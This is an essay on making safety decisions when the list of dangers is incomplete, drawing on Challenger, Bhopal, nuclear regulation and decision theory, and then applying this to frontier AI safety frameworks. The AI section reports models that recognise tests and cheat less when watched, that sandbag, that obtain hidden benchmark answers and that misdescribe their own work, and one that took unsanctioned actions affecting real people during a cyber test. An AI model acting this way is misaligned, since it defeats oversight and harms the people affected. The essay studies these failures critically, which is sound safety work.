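The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at the company that made the shuttle's boosters warned that cold might stop the O-rings from sealing. The discussion of past flights focused on those with damaged rings, and these had launched in both warm and cold weather. The presidential commission that investigated the accident looked at all the flights and found ring damage on all four of the coldest but on only three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of all four cold flights being among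 the seven with damage would have been about one in 300. People could see this strong warning in the data only if they included the flights without damage.

The second ring in each joint was supposed to be a backup for the first. Leveson writes that tests had shown many years earlier that the two rings were not independent, but nobody had recorded this in the database at the NASA centre where the launch decision was made. The people who needed to know still relied on the assumption that the rings were independent.

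Staff at Bhopal had also grown used to clogged pipes, which were a warning sign. India's official scientific investigation, which Bloch and Vaughen quote, found that the clogs were frequent and seemed "well accepted by the plant operating staff". Washing the pipes with water was hazardous, but it had become routine.

Engineers sometimes learn that a worrying sign is harmless, and then it can be right to relax a threshold. But they should have evidence of why the sign is harmless, which a run of safe flights doesn't provide. Agreeing on the threshold in advance, and requiring an outsider's consent to change it, makes it harder for a team to persuade itself that a worrying sign is normal.

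Collecting more indicators doesn't solve the problem. Leveson reports that the shuttle programme was collecting 600 metrics a month just before it lost Columbia in 2003, and that none of them helped to predict the accident. If each metric had only a 1% chance of a false alarm in a given month, NASA would have had six false alarms a month on average, and a real warning would have been hard to pick out. Leveson's team later listed 250 risks in NASA's new system of safety oversight, but most needed only shaping or hedging actions, not constant measurement.

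Acting on a warning also means paying a definite cost to avoid an accident that might never happen. Suppose an early shutdown for inspection costs $10 million and an accident would cost $10 billion. The shutdown is worth it if it reduces the chance of an accident by more than one in 1,000. But the manager who orders it has to explain the lost $10 million, and can rarely prove that the shutdown prevented an accident.

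Something like this happened at Davis-Besse. In late 2001, the NRC wanted plants with a high risk of cracked nozzles to inspect them by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, had planned to shut the plant down for refuelling at the end of March 2002. The two sides settled on 16 February, with some extra precautions in the meantime. This may have looked like a sensible compromise, since nobody knew about the cavity in the vessel's steel. The vessel held, but the plant ran for those extra weeks with the damage undetected.

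### Dangers that nobody is watching for

All these monitors track assumptions that somebody has already identified. The Basel test can detect overly frequent breaches because the bank counts them, and the Thames planners measure sea level because they know it matters. Nobody at Davis-Besse was measuring the thickness of the vessel head, because nobody expected it to change. To notice dangers like that, organisations have to rely on people reporting anything odd.

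Most of the screening criteria in the NRC's precursor programme name specific systems or failures, but one covers any event that an experienced reviewer thinks could have led to core damage. NASA has run a confidential reporting system since 1976 for pilots, controllers and mechanics to describe mistakes and near misses. Those who report an honest mistake can usually avoid a penalty for it. People can report a problem without knowing which assumption failed, or that an assumption was involved.

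Reporting is far from complete, however, because people may not notice a problem, may not think it worth mentioning, or may fear blame. One of the NRC's ten precursors for 2024 was a generator that failed during a test. The plant's owner filed no event report, and the NRC counted the failure because of an inspection. Given these gaps, Leveson expects incident reports to be of limited use as the main source of warnings, and recommends regular audits as well. A rise in reports is also ambiguous, since the plant may have become more dangerous or its staff more willing to speak up.

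Another option is to watch for symptoms that many causes would produce. At 10.20 on the night of the Bhopal disaster, the pressure in the tank was 1.1 bar. By 11.00, after a change of shift, it was 1.7 bar. The new operator may not have known the earlier reading, and assumed all was well because the normal range went up to 2.7 bar. According to the Loss Prevention Bulletin, nobody seems to have considered sudden rises in pressure, only whether each reading was within the limits. A rule to investigate any rapid rise could have revealed the reaction more than an hour before the pressure went off the scale, even if nobody guessed that water had got into the tank. With the cooling off and the flare out of service, that hour might not have been enough to stop the leak, but the plant could have used it to warn the people living nearby.

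## How should one decide when the list of dangers is incomplete?

At Bhopal, a better rule might have given people an hour's warning. But people make most safety decisions before there is any warning, and they often suspect that their list of dangers has gaps. They need a way to act sensibly before a new danger turns up and to adjust their beliefs when it does.

### Why updating can't find a missing cause

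Suppose a backup pump has failed and the engineers can think of two causes. They give a worn bearing a probability of two in three and an electrical fault one in three. Then they learn that the pump had been vibrating oddly, which they would expect in 1% of bearing failures and 2% of electrical faults. By Bayes' theorem, the new probability of a worn bearing is

(2/3 × 0.01) / (2/3 × 0.01 + 1/3 × 0.02) = 0.5

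The vibration fits neither cause well, yet the engineers still divide 100% of the probability between the two. If the actual cause is silt from the river, no amount of evidence will raise its probability, because silt isn't in the calculation. Listing it with a probability of zero wouldn't help, since zero multiplied by anything is still zero. An "other" category could take some of the probability, but the engineers would have to guess how often causes they can't name make a pump vibrate.

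Bayes' theorem doesn't cover what to do when someone suggests a danger that wasn't on the list, such as silt. Steele and Stefánsson write in *Beyond Uncertainty* that this kind of learning changes the set of possibilities itself, which traditional Bayesian theory doesn't address.

### Keeping the old ratios

The economists Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed a rule for such discoveries. In ordinary updating, a cause that people rule out gives up its probability to the remaining causes in proportion to what they already have. Karni and Vierø run this backwards, so that a newly discovered cause takes its probability from the old ones in proportion. For any two old causes A and B that exclude each other,

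P(A) / P(B) before the discovery = P(A) / P(B) after it

Going back to the engineers' first estimates, a worn bearing was twice as likely as an electrical fault, and it should stay twice as likely after somebody mentions silt. The rule gives no probability for silt itself. If the engineers settle on 25%, the other two causes share the remaining 75% in the same ratio as before. If they had kept 10% for "other", silt could come out of that and the older estimates need not change at all:

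| Cause | No "other" line: before | After | With an "other" line: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worn bearing | 67% | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Electrical fault | 33% | 25% | 30% | 30% |
| Silt | not listed | 25% | not listed | 6% |
| Other | not listed | not listed | 10% | 4% |

An engineer who thinks silt deserves 25% in the last column would have to admit that 10% for "other" was too low.

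Karni and Vierø derive the rule from assumptions about choice. Roughly, discovering a new possibility shouldn't change a person's preference between bets that differ only in what they pay under the old possibilities. This isn't always right, though it sounds reasonable.

The philosopher Anna Mahtani has a simple counterexample, which Steele and Stefánsson discuss. Suppose someone is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin, and you believe the tails side always shows a lion, so you give heads 50% and the lion 50%. Then you learn that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead, and you give Stonehenge 10%. Keeping the old ratio of heads to lion would mean 45% for each, but a fair coin still lands heads half the time. The right answer is 50% for heads and 40% for the lion, so the ratio has to change.

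The same thing happens in risk analysis. When the analysts of the imaginary plant treated its two pumps as independent, the failure of exactly one pump was about 2,000 times as likely as the failure of both. Once they allowed for a shared cause, it was only about 37 times as likely. The discovery changed the relative likelihood of two outcomes that were already on the list.

One defence of the rule splits such a discovery into two steps. People first become aware of the new possibility and keep the old ratios, and then they learn something from it and change them. Steele and Stefánsson reject this as artificial, since nothing happens between the two steps. They conclude that the ratio of two old possibilities stays the same when the discovery has no bearing on how they compare, and that no general rule covers the other cases. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) have since loosened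 the original theory so that a discovery can also rule out possibilities that people had taken seriously.

Adding a line to the table may therefore not be enough. A new cause of failure that affects only pumps can probably be added without changing the rest of the analysis. But if analysts discover a dependence between safeguards, they need to recalculate every scenario that includes those safeguards, even the ones they had discarded as negligible.

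### Expecting to be surprised

People often know they are likely to have missed something, even if they have no idea what. Steele and Stefánsson's main example is a proposal to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Nobody has tried this at anything near the required scale, so a policy-maker has good reason to expect side effects that aren't on any list.

They suggest adding a line only for what the policy-maker suspects she has left out, giving it a probability and a value, and then choosing the option with the best average outcome as usual. They doubt that anybody can make sense of a line for everything else that could happen.

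Suppose the listed outcomes have a total probability of 95% and are on average 10 units better than not spraying. The unlisted outcomes have the other 5%. Spraying is then worth trying only if the unlisted outcomes are, on average, no more than 190 units worse than not spraying, because 0.95 × 10 = 0.05 × 190. A policy-maker who fears something worse than that can reasonably refuse, even though the listed outcomes are better on average. But not spraying also has unlisted outcomes, since a hotter planet may change in ways nobody has predicted, and the decision depends on the difference between the two sets of unlisted outcomes.

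Karni and Vierø (2016) also model people who expect to discover outcomes they can't yet imagine. Steele and Stefánsson say that in this theory, the value a person gives to the unknown reflects how much she likes surprises in general. They think she can do better by looking at experience. For instance, she might expect the worst of a new technology because the unforeseen effects of earlier ones disrupted nature and society. That record is open to dispute, since their own examples of unforeseen results include both the global warming that followed industrialisation and the pocket computers that followed the first computer networks.

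They add a condition they call Awareness Reflection. If a person expects to become more aware, and nothing else about her will change, her present belief should equal the average of the beliefs she expects to hold later. Suppose an analyst gives unlisted causes a 10% chance of being behind the next pump failure, and an outside review is coming. She thinks the review is equally likely to find nothing, which would lower her figure to 6%, or to find a new cause, which would raise it to 34%. The average is 20%, so her figure should be 20% now. Otherwise a bookmaker could offer her bets that she would consider fair individually but that together guarantee she loses money.

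This is useful advice for organisations whose estimates tend to be revised in one direction. If outside reviews have nearly always raised the calculated risk of a new system, its analysts can add the usual increase to their estimate before the next review. The allowances that Benjamin and colleagues proposed for new spacecraft work in much the same way. However, the condition only requires a person's beliefs to be consistent with each other, so an optimist who expects every review to leave her estimate at 1% also meets it.

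### A risk estimate that doesn't decide alone

The NRC doesn't rely on one number to deal with the unknown. When the owner of a nuclear plant wants to change something its licence depends on, such as how often staff test a pump, the agency's staff follow the NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), usually known as Regulatory Guide 1.174. They expect the change to satisfy five principles:

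- It meets the current regulations, unless the owner is asking for an exemption.
- It is consistent with defence in depth, which means having several layers of protection.
- It keeps sufficient safety margins.
- Any increase in risk is small and fits the agency's safety goals.
- The owner monitors the effects.

The calculated risk falls under the fourth principle, and meeting that principle doesn't excuse failing another. Suppose the owner of the imaginary plant wants to remove one of the two backup pumps. With both pumps and some shared failures, the core suffers damage about 0.5 times per million years. With one pump, the figure is 10. The increase of 9.5 just passes if the regulator counts up to 10 per million years as small. But if the remaining pump then stopped for any reason, including one nobody has listed, only the operators could keep a loss of cooling from damaging the core. The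 regulator's staff could refuse the change on the grounds of defence in depth without disputing the calculation.

The NRC admits that it could in theory have allowed larger increases in risk, as long as the public remained adequately protected. It says it was stricter because of uncertainty and because new safety issues keep emerging even though the industry is mature. Monitoring has a similar purpose. Drouin and colleagues recommend it, along with feedback and corrective action, for dealing with completeness uncertainty.

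Nathan Siu, a risk adviser at the agency, applied the five principles to the feather-and-wax wings that Daedalus built in the Greek myth. In *PRA and Risk-Informed Decision Making at the NRC* (Siu, 2020), an imaginary Minoan regulator finds no applicable regulations, no defence in depth, unknown margins and heavy reliance on Daedalus's skill, although monitoring is possible. Daedalus had thought of flying too high and too low, but Siu's longer list of dangers includes turbulence, a mid-air collision and action by a deity. Even without calculating the risk, a regulator could see that the proposal had little protection against a mistake in the calculation.

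### Margins, layers and a way back

A safety margin can protect against a cause that nobody has identified. If the core needs 100 litres of water a second and the pump delivers 200, the plant can lose half the flow and still cool the core, whether the cause is silt, a leak, a worn motor or something the engineers never considered. But the engineers have to build the margin into the right variable, and it has to be large enough to cover the loss. Extra pumping capacity doesn't help if the intake is completely blocked or the water goes to the wrong place.

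Defence in depth covers some of these larger failures. *The Role of Defense in Depth in a Risk-Informed Regulatory System* (Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, 1999) describes the traditional approach, in which designers repeatedly ask what would happen if a given barrier failed. A reactor therefore has a containment building and an emergency plan, no matter how unlikely its designers think a core meltdown is.

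Layered protection works well only if one cause can't defeat several layers. Siu describes how a storm in December 1999 drove waves over and around the dike at the Blayais nuclear plant in France. Water passed through openings inside the plant, burst a fire door and flooded important rooms. Two reactors lost their outside power supply, and two lost pumps for emergency cooling and for spraying the containment. The storm also cut off access to the site, so outside help was not independent of the other layers. Layers can also interfere with each other. At Fukushima, staff delayed releasing pressure from a containment until they had confirmed that people nearby had left.

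Decision-makers can also take steps they can undo. Steele and Stefánsson open their book with a conservationist deciding whether to release a moth that might eat the prickly pear, an invasive cactus. The example comes from Australia, where people released such a moth in the 1920s and it destroyed the cactus. Other species introduced there turned out much worse. If the moth had started eating native plants, nobody could have removed it, which is a strong argument for testing such species in an enclosure first.

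A trial protects only against harm that shows up during the trial. Suppose a new pump design has a hidden fault that causes a failure once in 100 plant-years. A one-year trial at a single plant has a 1% chance of revealing it. Ten plants running the pump for five years have about a 39% chance, so the fault would probably still go unnoticed. The step being tried also has to remain reversible. Spraying particles into the atmosphere might be easy to stop after a year, but if countries did it for decades while greenhouse gases kept building up, stopping suddenly would cause rapid warming, which could be very dangerous.

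### Plans that do tolerably well in many futures

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed robust decision making, a method for choosing among plans when people can't agree on a model or on the probabilities. Analysts run a proposed plan through hundreds or thousands of simulated futures, each with a different combination of assumptions, rather than starting with a prediction. Then they look for what the bad outcomes have in common, change the plan to deal with it, and run the futures again. A computer can help by sorting the bad cases into a few groups that people can understand and discuss.

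One way to compare plans is by regret, the difference between what a plan costs in some future and what the best plan for that future would have cost. Suppose a town is choosing a sea wall, and the figures below are total costs in millions of dollars, including flood damage:

| Plan | Sea rises slowly | Moderately | Fast | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low wall | 10 | 30 | 100 | 50 |
| High wall | 50 | 50 | 50 | 40 |
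| Low wall on foundations strong enough to raise it later | 15 | 35 | 60 | 10 |

The wall that can be raised is never the cheapest choice, but it costs at most $10 million more than the cheapest. A town would choose the plain low wall if it were certain that sea-level rise would be slow or moderate. Without that certainty, it has a good reason to pay $5 million for the stronger foundations.

Lempert and David Groves applied the method to the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which manages water for a growing region east of Los Angeles. The agency planned to meet much of its future demand with groundwater and recycled water. Lempert and Groves found that the plan did badly mainly when three things happened together: rainfall dropped sharply, climate change reduced imported water more than expected, and less rain soaked into the ground. The plan worked in many more of the simulated futures when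 it included using water more efficiently from the start and adding further measures if supplies ran low.

This result is more useful to a water manager than an average over all the futures, because the agency can watch for each of the three conditions. But every future in the simulation was a combination of factors that the modellers had included. If they left out groundwater pollution, running more combinations wouldn't reveal that a pollutant could make the water undrinkable. Steele and Stefánsson suggest a modest view of such methods, in which analysts hope, but can't be sure, that they have covered the possibilities well enough for later discoveries to fill in details without changing which plan looks best.

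### When to stop

All these precautions cost money, and people can always ask for more. The NRC (1999) counted the habit of asking "what if we are wrong" among the main strengths of its traditional rules, but however many barriers a plant has, somebody can still ask what happens if they all fail.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which advises the agency, complained that officials were making "arbitrary appeals" to defence in depth to avoid changes that risk analysis supported. For example, it said such concerns had delayed requirements for digital control systems. It wanted officials to show that each extra layer was necessary and to say how much protection would be enough. It suggested setting a limit on the uncertainty of a risk estimate as well as on the risk itself. Designers would then add protection until the plant met both limits.

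That would provide a stopping point for uncertainty that analysts can calculate. For the rest, the committee relied on judgement. For example, analyses of fires at nuclear plants left out smoke, and the committee's answer was to require barriers against it. This is sensible, but smoke was a known danger, so the example doesn't show how to handle dangers that nobody has noticed. The committee conceded that its ideas did not settle the matter, and the agency still has no general test for how much defence in depth is enough. According to an industry comment on a draft of the NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.174, the commissioners decided in 2016 against formal criteria for adequacy.

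If a regulator with a fixed limit on risk leaves unknown dangers out of the total until somebody can describe them, the effect is the same as giving them a probability of zero. Hardly anybody believes the probability is zero, and the early records of rockets and the 787's batteries suggest that zero can be a very bad estimate for new designs.

Someone choosing between options has a better reason to set unknown dangers aside, because those dangers matter only if they affect the options differently. Steele and Stefánsson point out that a person choosing a pension fund can ignore the chance of a meteorite wiping out humanity, since it would ruin every fund equally. The same reasoning answers the worry that dropping a pencil might destroy the world. It also gives a rough guide to where to add protection. A pump much like those that have run for decades needs little more protection than the pump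 it replaces. A new type of reactor needs more, and so does anything that people couldn't switch off or repair if something unexpected happened.

This still doesn't produce an exact figure, and two careful regulators could choose different ones. But they can choose before they know which project will benefit, write down their reasons, and later adjust the allowance depending on how many surprises turn up. Officials can much more easily abuse an allowance they invent for each case, either to block a change they dislike or to approve one they want.

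## Which assumptions do AI safety frameworks rest on, and which have failed?

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks from its most capable models. Some AI companies have tried to write these rules before knowing which models they will affect. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, companies promised to publish such policies. Twelve had done so when SaferAI, which studies how AI companies manage risk, reviewed them in 2025.

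### From a test to a safeguard

The frameworks mostly follow the same logic. A company first names a few kinds of catastrophe, or risk domains, that its models might help cause. SaferAI's review, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), found that nine of the twelve companies name two to four. The usual ones are cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, large-scale manipulation, and loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the wishes of the people running it.

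For each domain, the company sets a threshold, which is an ability that would make a model dangerous, such as giving a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. The company then tests each new model. A model that crosses the threshold needs stronger safeguards, which may include filters that block dangerous requests and better security against theft of the model. A company that can't provide the safeguards is supposed to pause, though most companies leave themselves some discretion.

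A recent example is Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), whose two names refer to one underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos is for organisations Anthropic has approved. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached its higher biology threshold, which concerns novel weapons.

This logic depends on at least six assumptions:

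| What the company does | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Chooses the risk domains | The named domains cover what matters |
| Tests what the model can do | The tests draw out its abilities |
| Tests how the model behaves | It will behave the same way in use |
| Compares the results with a threshold | Test scores track real danger |
| Reads the model's written reasoning | The reasoning shows what the model is doing |
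| Runs the tests | The test environment contains the model |

If the six assumptions were independent and each had a 90% chance of holding, the chance of all six holding would be about 53% (0.9⁶). A failed assumption needn't lead to harm, because companies have other protections, but it removes part of the reason for believing a model is safe.

### Do the named domains cover what matters?

Stelling and colleagues took 65 criteria from established practice in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. The researchers scored each company's framework on each criterion from 0%, if the framework didn't mention the matter, to 100%.

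The median company scored 18%. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The researchers admit that their standard is aspirational, but most companies could do much better by copying commitments that others have already made. A company that adopted the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%.

The scores for finding unknown kinds of risk were lower still. Nine companies scored 0%, and the other three scored no more than 10%. Nvidia, for example, says that it may test for "emerging risks", but no company describes a process for finding kinds of risk that it hasn't already named. An earlier version of OpenAI's framework did provide for dedicated work on finding new categories of risk, and it acknowledged that the existing ones were "almost certainly not exhaustive".

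The companies' lists also differ. Google DeepMind covers all four usual domains. Cohere leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons, and AI systems that act or copy themselves autonomously, because it considers the research on these dangers immature. Immature research is a reason to be uncertain about a danger, but it doesn't show that the danger is small. Cohere might have a better argument if its models were too weak to cause such harm.

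Designers of safety tests also concentrate on familiar dangers. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. Of these, 170 tested only for known risks with predetermined triggers, such as a fixed list of harmful requests, and just two tested for dangers that nobody had anticipated.

Nobody has shown that the usual domains omit something catastrophic. But as *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out, the catastrophes that such analyses are meant to anticipate haven't happened, so there is no record to check the lists against. Few companies have promised to look for evidence that a domain is missing.

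SaferAI's scores reflect how Stelling and colleagues judged what the frameworks promised, not what the companies did. A company may search for new risks without having promised to, or break a promise it has made. For example, xAI released its model Grok 4 without the documentation it had committed to publish. The scores also describe the frameworks of 2025, and Anthropic replaced its version in February 2026.

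### Do tests draw out what a model can do?

A single success shows that a model has an ability, but repeated failures are harder to interpret, because the testers may have given it poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little time. The model might also have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) therefore treats test results as lower bounds on what a model can do. A framework needs an upper bound, since it has to show that a model is below a threshold.

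In June, METR (2026), an independent organisation that tests AI models, used 38 of its hardest software tasks to look for an upper bound on the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5. The model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated could solve, and METR concluded that it could not establish an upper bound with these tasks. It still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. The model sometimes misread complicated instructions and made poor choices in open-ended research, and earlier trends also supported this judgement.

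For Mythos 5.1, released in September, METR relied mainly on those trends and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR also ran a few tests of its own over ten working days. In November, METR thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, but said it was uncertain. Anthropic could review and edit both summaries before METR approved the final text.

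This evidence is reasonable, but instead of assuming that its tests would reveal a dangerous ability, METR now has to assume that Anthropic's information is accurate and that the next model will roughly follow the trend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as one of its limitations that abilities might change suddenly as models grow.

Measuring what people accomplish with a model relies less on artificial tasks, but it happens after the developer has begun using the model. In early November, METR published a separate assessment, based on much more internal information, of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reports METR's estimate as a factor of about 1.9, possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, thinks Anthropic was wrong to decide that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the company's threshold for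 automating research.

### Does a model behave the same way in use?

Models increasingly recognise tests. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* described cases where a model worked out which benchmark it was taking and obtained the hidden answers. A model that recognises a test of its conduct might behave well only during the test.

Anthropic has tried to measure how common this is. Its investigators use tools that give some information about a model's internal states, so they can look for awareness that the model doesn't mention. Another model then scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of being in a test seems to have affected a concrete choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, gives the results from Anthropic's latest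 system card (the document in which a company reports its tests of a new model):

| Model | Share of audit transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

The post criticises the card for giving little or no indication of how the awareness changed behaviour. This matters because a model that stops cheating when it suspects a test makes the test misleading, whereas merely remarking that it seems to be in a test is harmless.

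A small experiment suggests that the second kind of change does occur. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the LessWrong writer peralice gave two models a task designed to tempt them into cheating. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. Adding one line that identified the task as part of a benchmark of its behaviour reduced this to 7%. The same line reduced Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%.

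The experiment took a couple of days and used one task for this comparison, so peralice rightly calls it tentative. Fable 5.2 also rarely cheated in most of the other tasks designed as traps, but it did cheat on an ordinary programming benchmark that happened to have exploitable flaws. We would expect this if the model were good at recognising traps, but the two kinds of task may differ in other ways.

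Better recognition could make a model look safer without making it any safer. Suppose two models cheat in 34% of tasks when they don't recognise a test and in 7% when they do. One recognises half of its tests, so its measured rate is

0.5 × 34% + 0.5 × 7% = 20.5%

Its successor recognises 90% of them, and its measured rate is

0.1 × 34% + 0.9 × 7% = 9.7%

The company would see cheating fall by more than half, although both models would still cheat 34% of the time in ordinary use. To notice this, the company would have to estimate both rates separately. Anthropic also encourages its models to behave the same way whether or not they think somebody is testing them. If that worked perfectly, recognising a test would do no harm, but the experiment suggests it doesn't yet work perfectly.

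A model that recognises a test could hide an ability as well as bad behaviour. Recognition can therefore break two of the six assumptions at once, just as the shared cause stopped both backup pumps. The chance that all six hold may be higher than the 53% calculated for independent assumptions, but the chance that several fail together is also higher.

### Do test scores track real danger?

Jackson and colleagues think benchmarks are most useful for showing whether an ability exists, and much less useful for showing how likely people are to use it or how much damage that would cause.

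In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues tested this link in a laboratory by randomly assigning 153 novices to work with or without help from AI models. The models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. If good answers to written questions carried over directly into laboratory skill, the group with AI should have done clearly better.

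That result is reassuring about novices using mid-2025 models. However, a trial of this size could miss a modest benefit, and it doesn't show how much AI helps experts. Late-2026 models are also far more capable.

Anthropic has tried to get closer to real research by asking teams to work on biology problems with its models. In the results for Mythos 5.2, which Mowshowitz quotes, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the reports made with Opus 5.5. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

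Mowshowitz agrees that the model had not reached Anthropic's higher biology threshold, but asks what result would have shown that it had. He also doubts that the method would catch a sudden jump in advance. Other companies' thresholds are often just as vague. Eight of the twelve scored 10% or less for stating thresholds as numbers, and phrases such as "meaningful uplift" are common.

A test score also leaves out how often a dangerous situation arises. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are:

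exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × share of all requests

In Yu and colleagues' example, an older Anthropic model refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 80.6% of those about violence or extremism. Such requests made up 0.05% and 0.79% of real requests, respectively. The formula gives about 11 unrefused requests per million for self-harm and about 1,500 for violence or extremism, roughly 140 times as many. Yu and colleagues print a much higher figure for violence, but it doesn't follow from their formula. Even the corrected figures don't account for severity, so they can't show which category is more dangerous.

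### Does written reasoning show what a model is doing?

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. Companies can read it, or have another model read it, to look for cheating and deception.

A model's reasoning can leave out something that affects what the model does. As cheema explains, a model may mention in its reasoning that it seems to be in a test, or it may recognise the test without writing anything about it, in which case only tools that examine its internal states can reveal the recognition. Anthropic's figure of 43% for Mythos 5.2 comes from such tools, so reading only the reasoning might have revealed fewer cases. But the figure doesn't separate the two kinds of case, so it can't show how often the reasoning leaves out something important.

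A model's account of its finished work can also be misleading. Fable 5.2 described numbers that differed from the ones in its code. Its accounts seemed so honest when peralice first read them that the automatic graders appeared to have wrongly flagged cheating. Comparing the accounts with the code exposed the problem, but that takes more work than reading the accounts alone.

### Does the test environment contain the model?

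According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs of a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute.

After this and other disclosures, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (models with aims their developers didn't intend) from "very low" to "low". This is the clearest failure of the six, because the harm occurred during the testing that was supposed to show whether the model was safe. Safeguards that a company adds only at release can't prevent such harm. The assumption is also one of the easier ones to repair, since testers control the test environment, whereas they can't directly control whether a model recognises a test.

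### Do companies state what they assume?

One of SaferAI's criteria is whether a company states the assumptions that its protections against loss of control rely on. Ten of the twelve companies scored 10% or less. Google DeepMind scored highest, at 50%. It acknowledged that such protections depend on assumptions, for example about what a model is inclined to do, but didn't list the assumptions behind any particular protection. Meta acknowledged that deception by a model could make test results unreliable.

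Anthropic's *Risk Report* goes further than the framework that SaferAI scored. It presents its argument about misaligned models as eight numbered claims, some with supporting claims, so readers can see which claims the argument depends on most.

The reassuring conclusion depends heavily on claim 3, that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". If that were false, the company would have to rely on claim 6, that catastrophic harm from such misalignment is only "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

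Anthropic supports claim 3 with both its experience of earlier models and its assessment of how the new ones behave. The experience is good evidence only if the new models resemble the earlier ones. The assessment depends on tests, and according to the report, models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. Some of the evidence for claim 3 is therefore vulnerable to the problem that peralice found, though this doesn't show that the claim is false.

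Claim 7 in Anthropic's report is "Threat modeling is sufficient", where threat modelling means working out how harm could come about. This is a claim of completeness, and critics can try to refute it because Anthropic states it openly. However, the report doesn't show that other companies have begun to do the same.

### Can older methods be adapted?

Nuclear engineers assess a plant by listing what can fail and tracing the consequences. Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts and published their conclusions in September 2026. They explain that this method fits general-purpose AI poorly because it assumes people can identify most kinds of failure in advance. A pump has one function, but people can use the same AI model to write software, give medical advice or plan a fraud. The model's abilities can also change quickly, and the harm depends on what its users do and how well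 their targets defend themselves.

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, adds that engineers developed many of these methods for parts that wear out or break at random, where they can calculate a failure rate by counting. Software usually fails because of its design, so a flaw may cause no trouble for years and then cause a failure whenever certain conditions arise. Khlaaf also thinks that nobody can properly assess a general-purpose model without a defined range of operating conditions. She suggests defining one as developers of self-driving cars do, by specifying where and when the system is supposed to work.

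Restricting the analysis to a few uses should help with an AI system that only schedules hospital appointments. It helps much less with a model that a company sells for almost any purpose, because the analysis would leave out the model's other uses.

Because analysts can model only a few scenarios, Jackson and colleagues think many current risk estimates may be lower bounds. If the modelled scenarios have a combined risk of one in 10,000 per year and account for half of the total risk, the total is one in 5,000 per year. If they account for a tenth of it, the total is one in 1,000. Because nobody knows the share, such an estimate can't show that the total risk is below a limit, though it can still help a company choose between two safeguards.

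The estimates also tend to treat a model's abilities as independent. If an attack has five steps, each with a 50% chance of success, the whole attack has about a 3% chance of succeeding when the steps are independent, but a 50% chance when a single underlying ability determines the outcome of every step. Jackson and colleagues expect abilities to be closely related, because a model that is good at one part of an attack is likely to be good at others. But modelling every relationship is laborious, since ten variables have 45 pairs.

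Wisakanto and colleagues argue that risk assessment is worth adapting anyway. They think current AI assessments often test a few familiar dangers and leave the assumptions undocumented. Their method has three main parts:

- Analysts search systematically through a model's abilities, its specialised knowledge, what its surroundings allow it to do, and the parts of society it could affect. They consider incompetence as well as competence, and look for combinations.
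- They trace how each feature could lead to harm, then start from the harm and work backwards to what could have caused it.
- They place each risk in a broad band, such as between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000, and record the evidence and assumptions behind that judgement.

This method should find more than a short list of familiar scenarios would, and its broad bands avoid the false precision of exact probabilities based on little data. But the categories that guide the search may leave something out, and Wisakanto and colleagues accept that no current method can guarantee safety. Jackson and colleagues call the approach "robust and defensible", but Wisakanto is one of their co-authors, so this isn't an independent endorsement. A better test would be to give the method to analysts who don't know about a past incident and see whether they find its cause.

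Tracking assumptions may be easier than listing them all. Jackson and colleagues propose recording the evidence for each assumption in a risk model and how confident the analysts are in that assumption. Analysts could then use incident reports and usage data to identify which assumptions to re-examine. Most of the workshop's participants favoured updating a risk model whenever the evidence changes substantially, for example when a much more capable AI model appears or an assumption fails, and not only on fixed dates. Anthropic released three versions of Mythos in the five months from June to November 2026, so a risk model reviewed once a year could easily be two versions out of date.

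## How can an AI safety framework be revised without losing its force?

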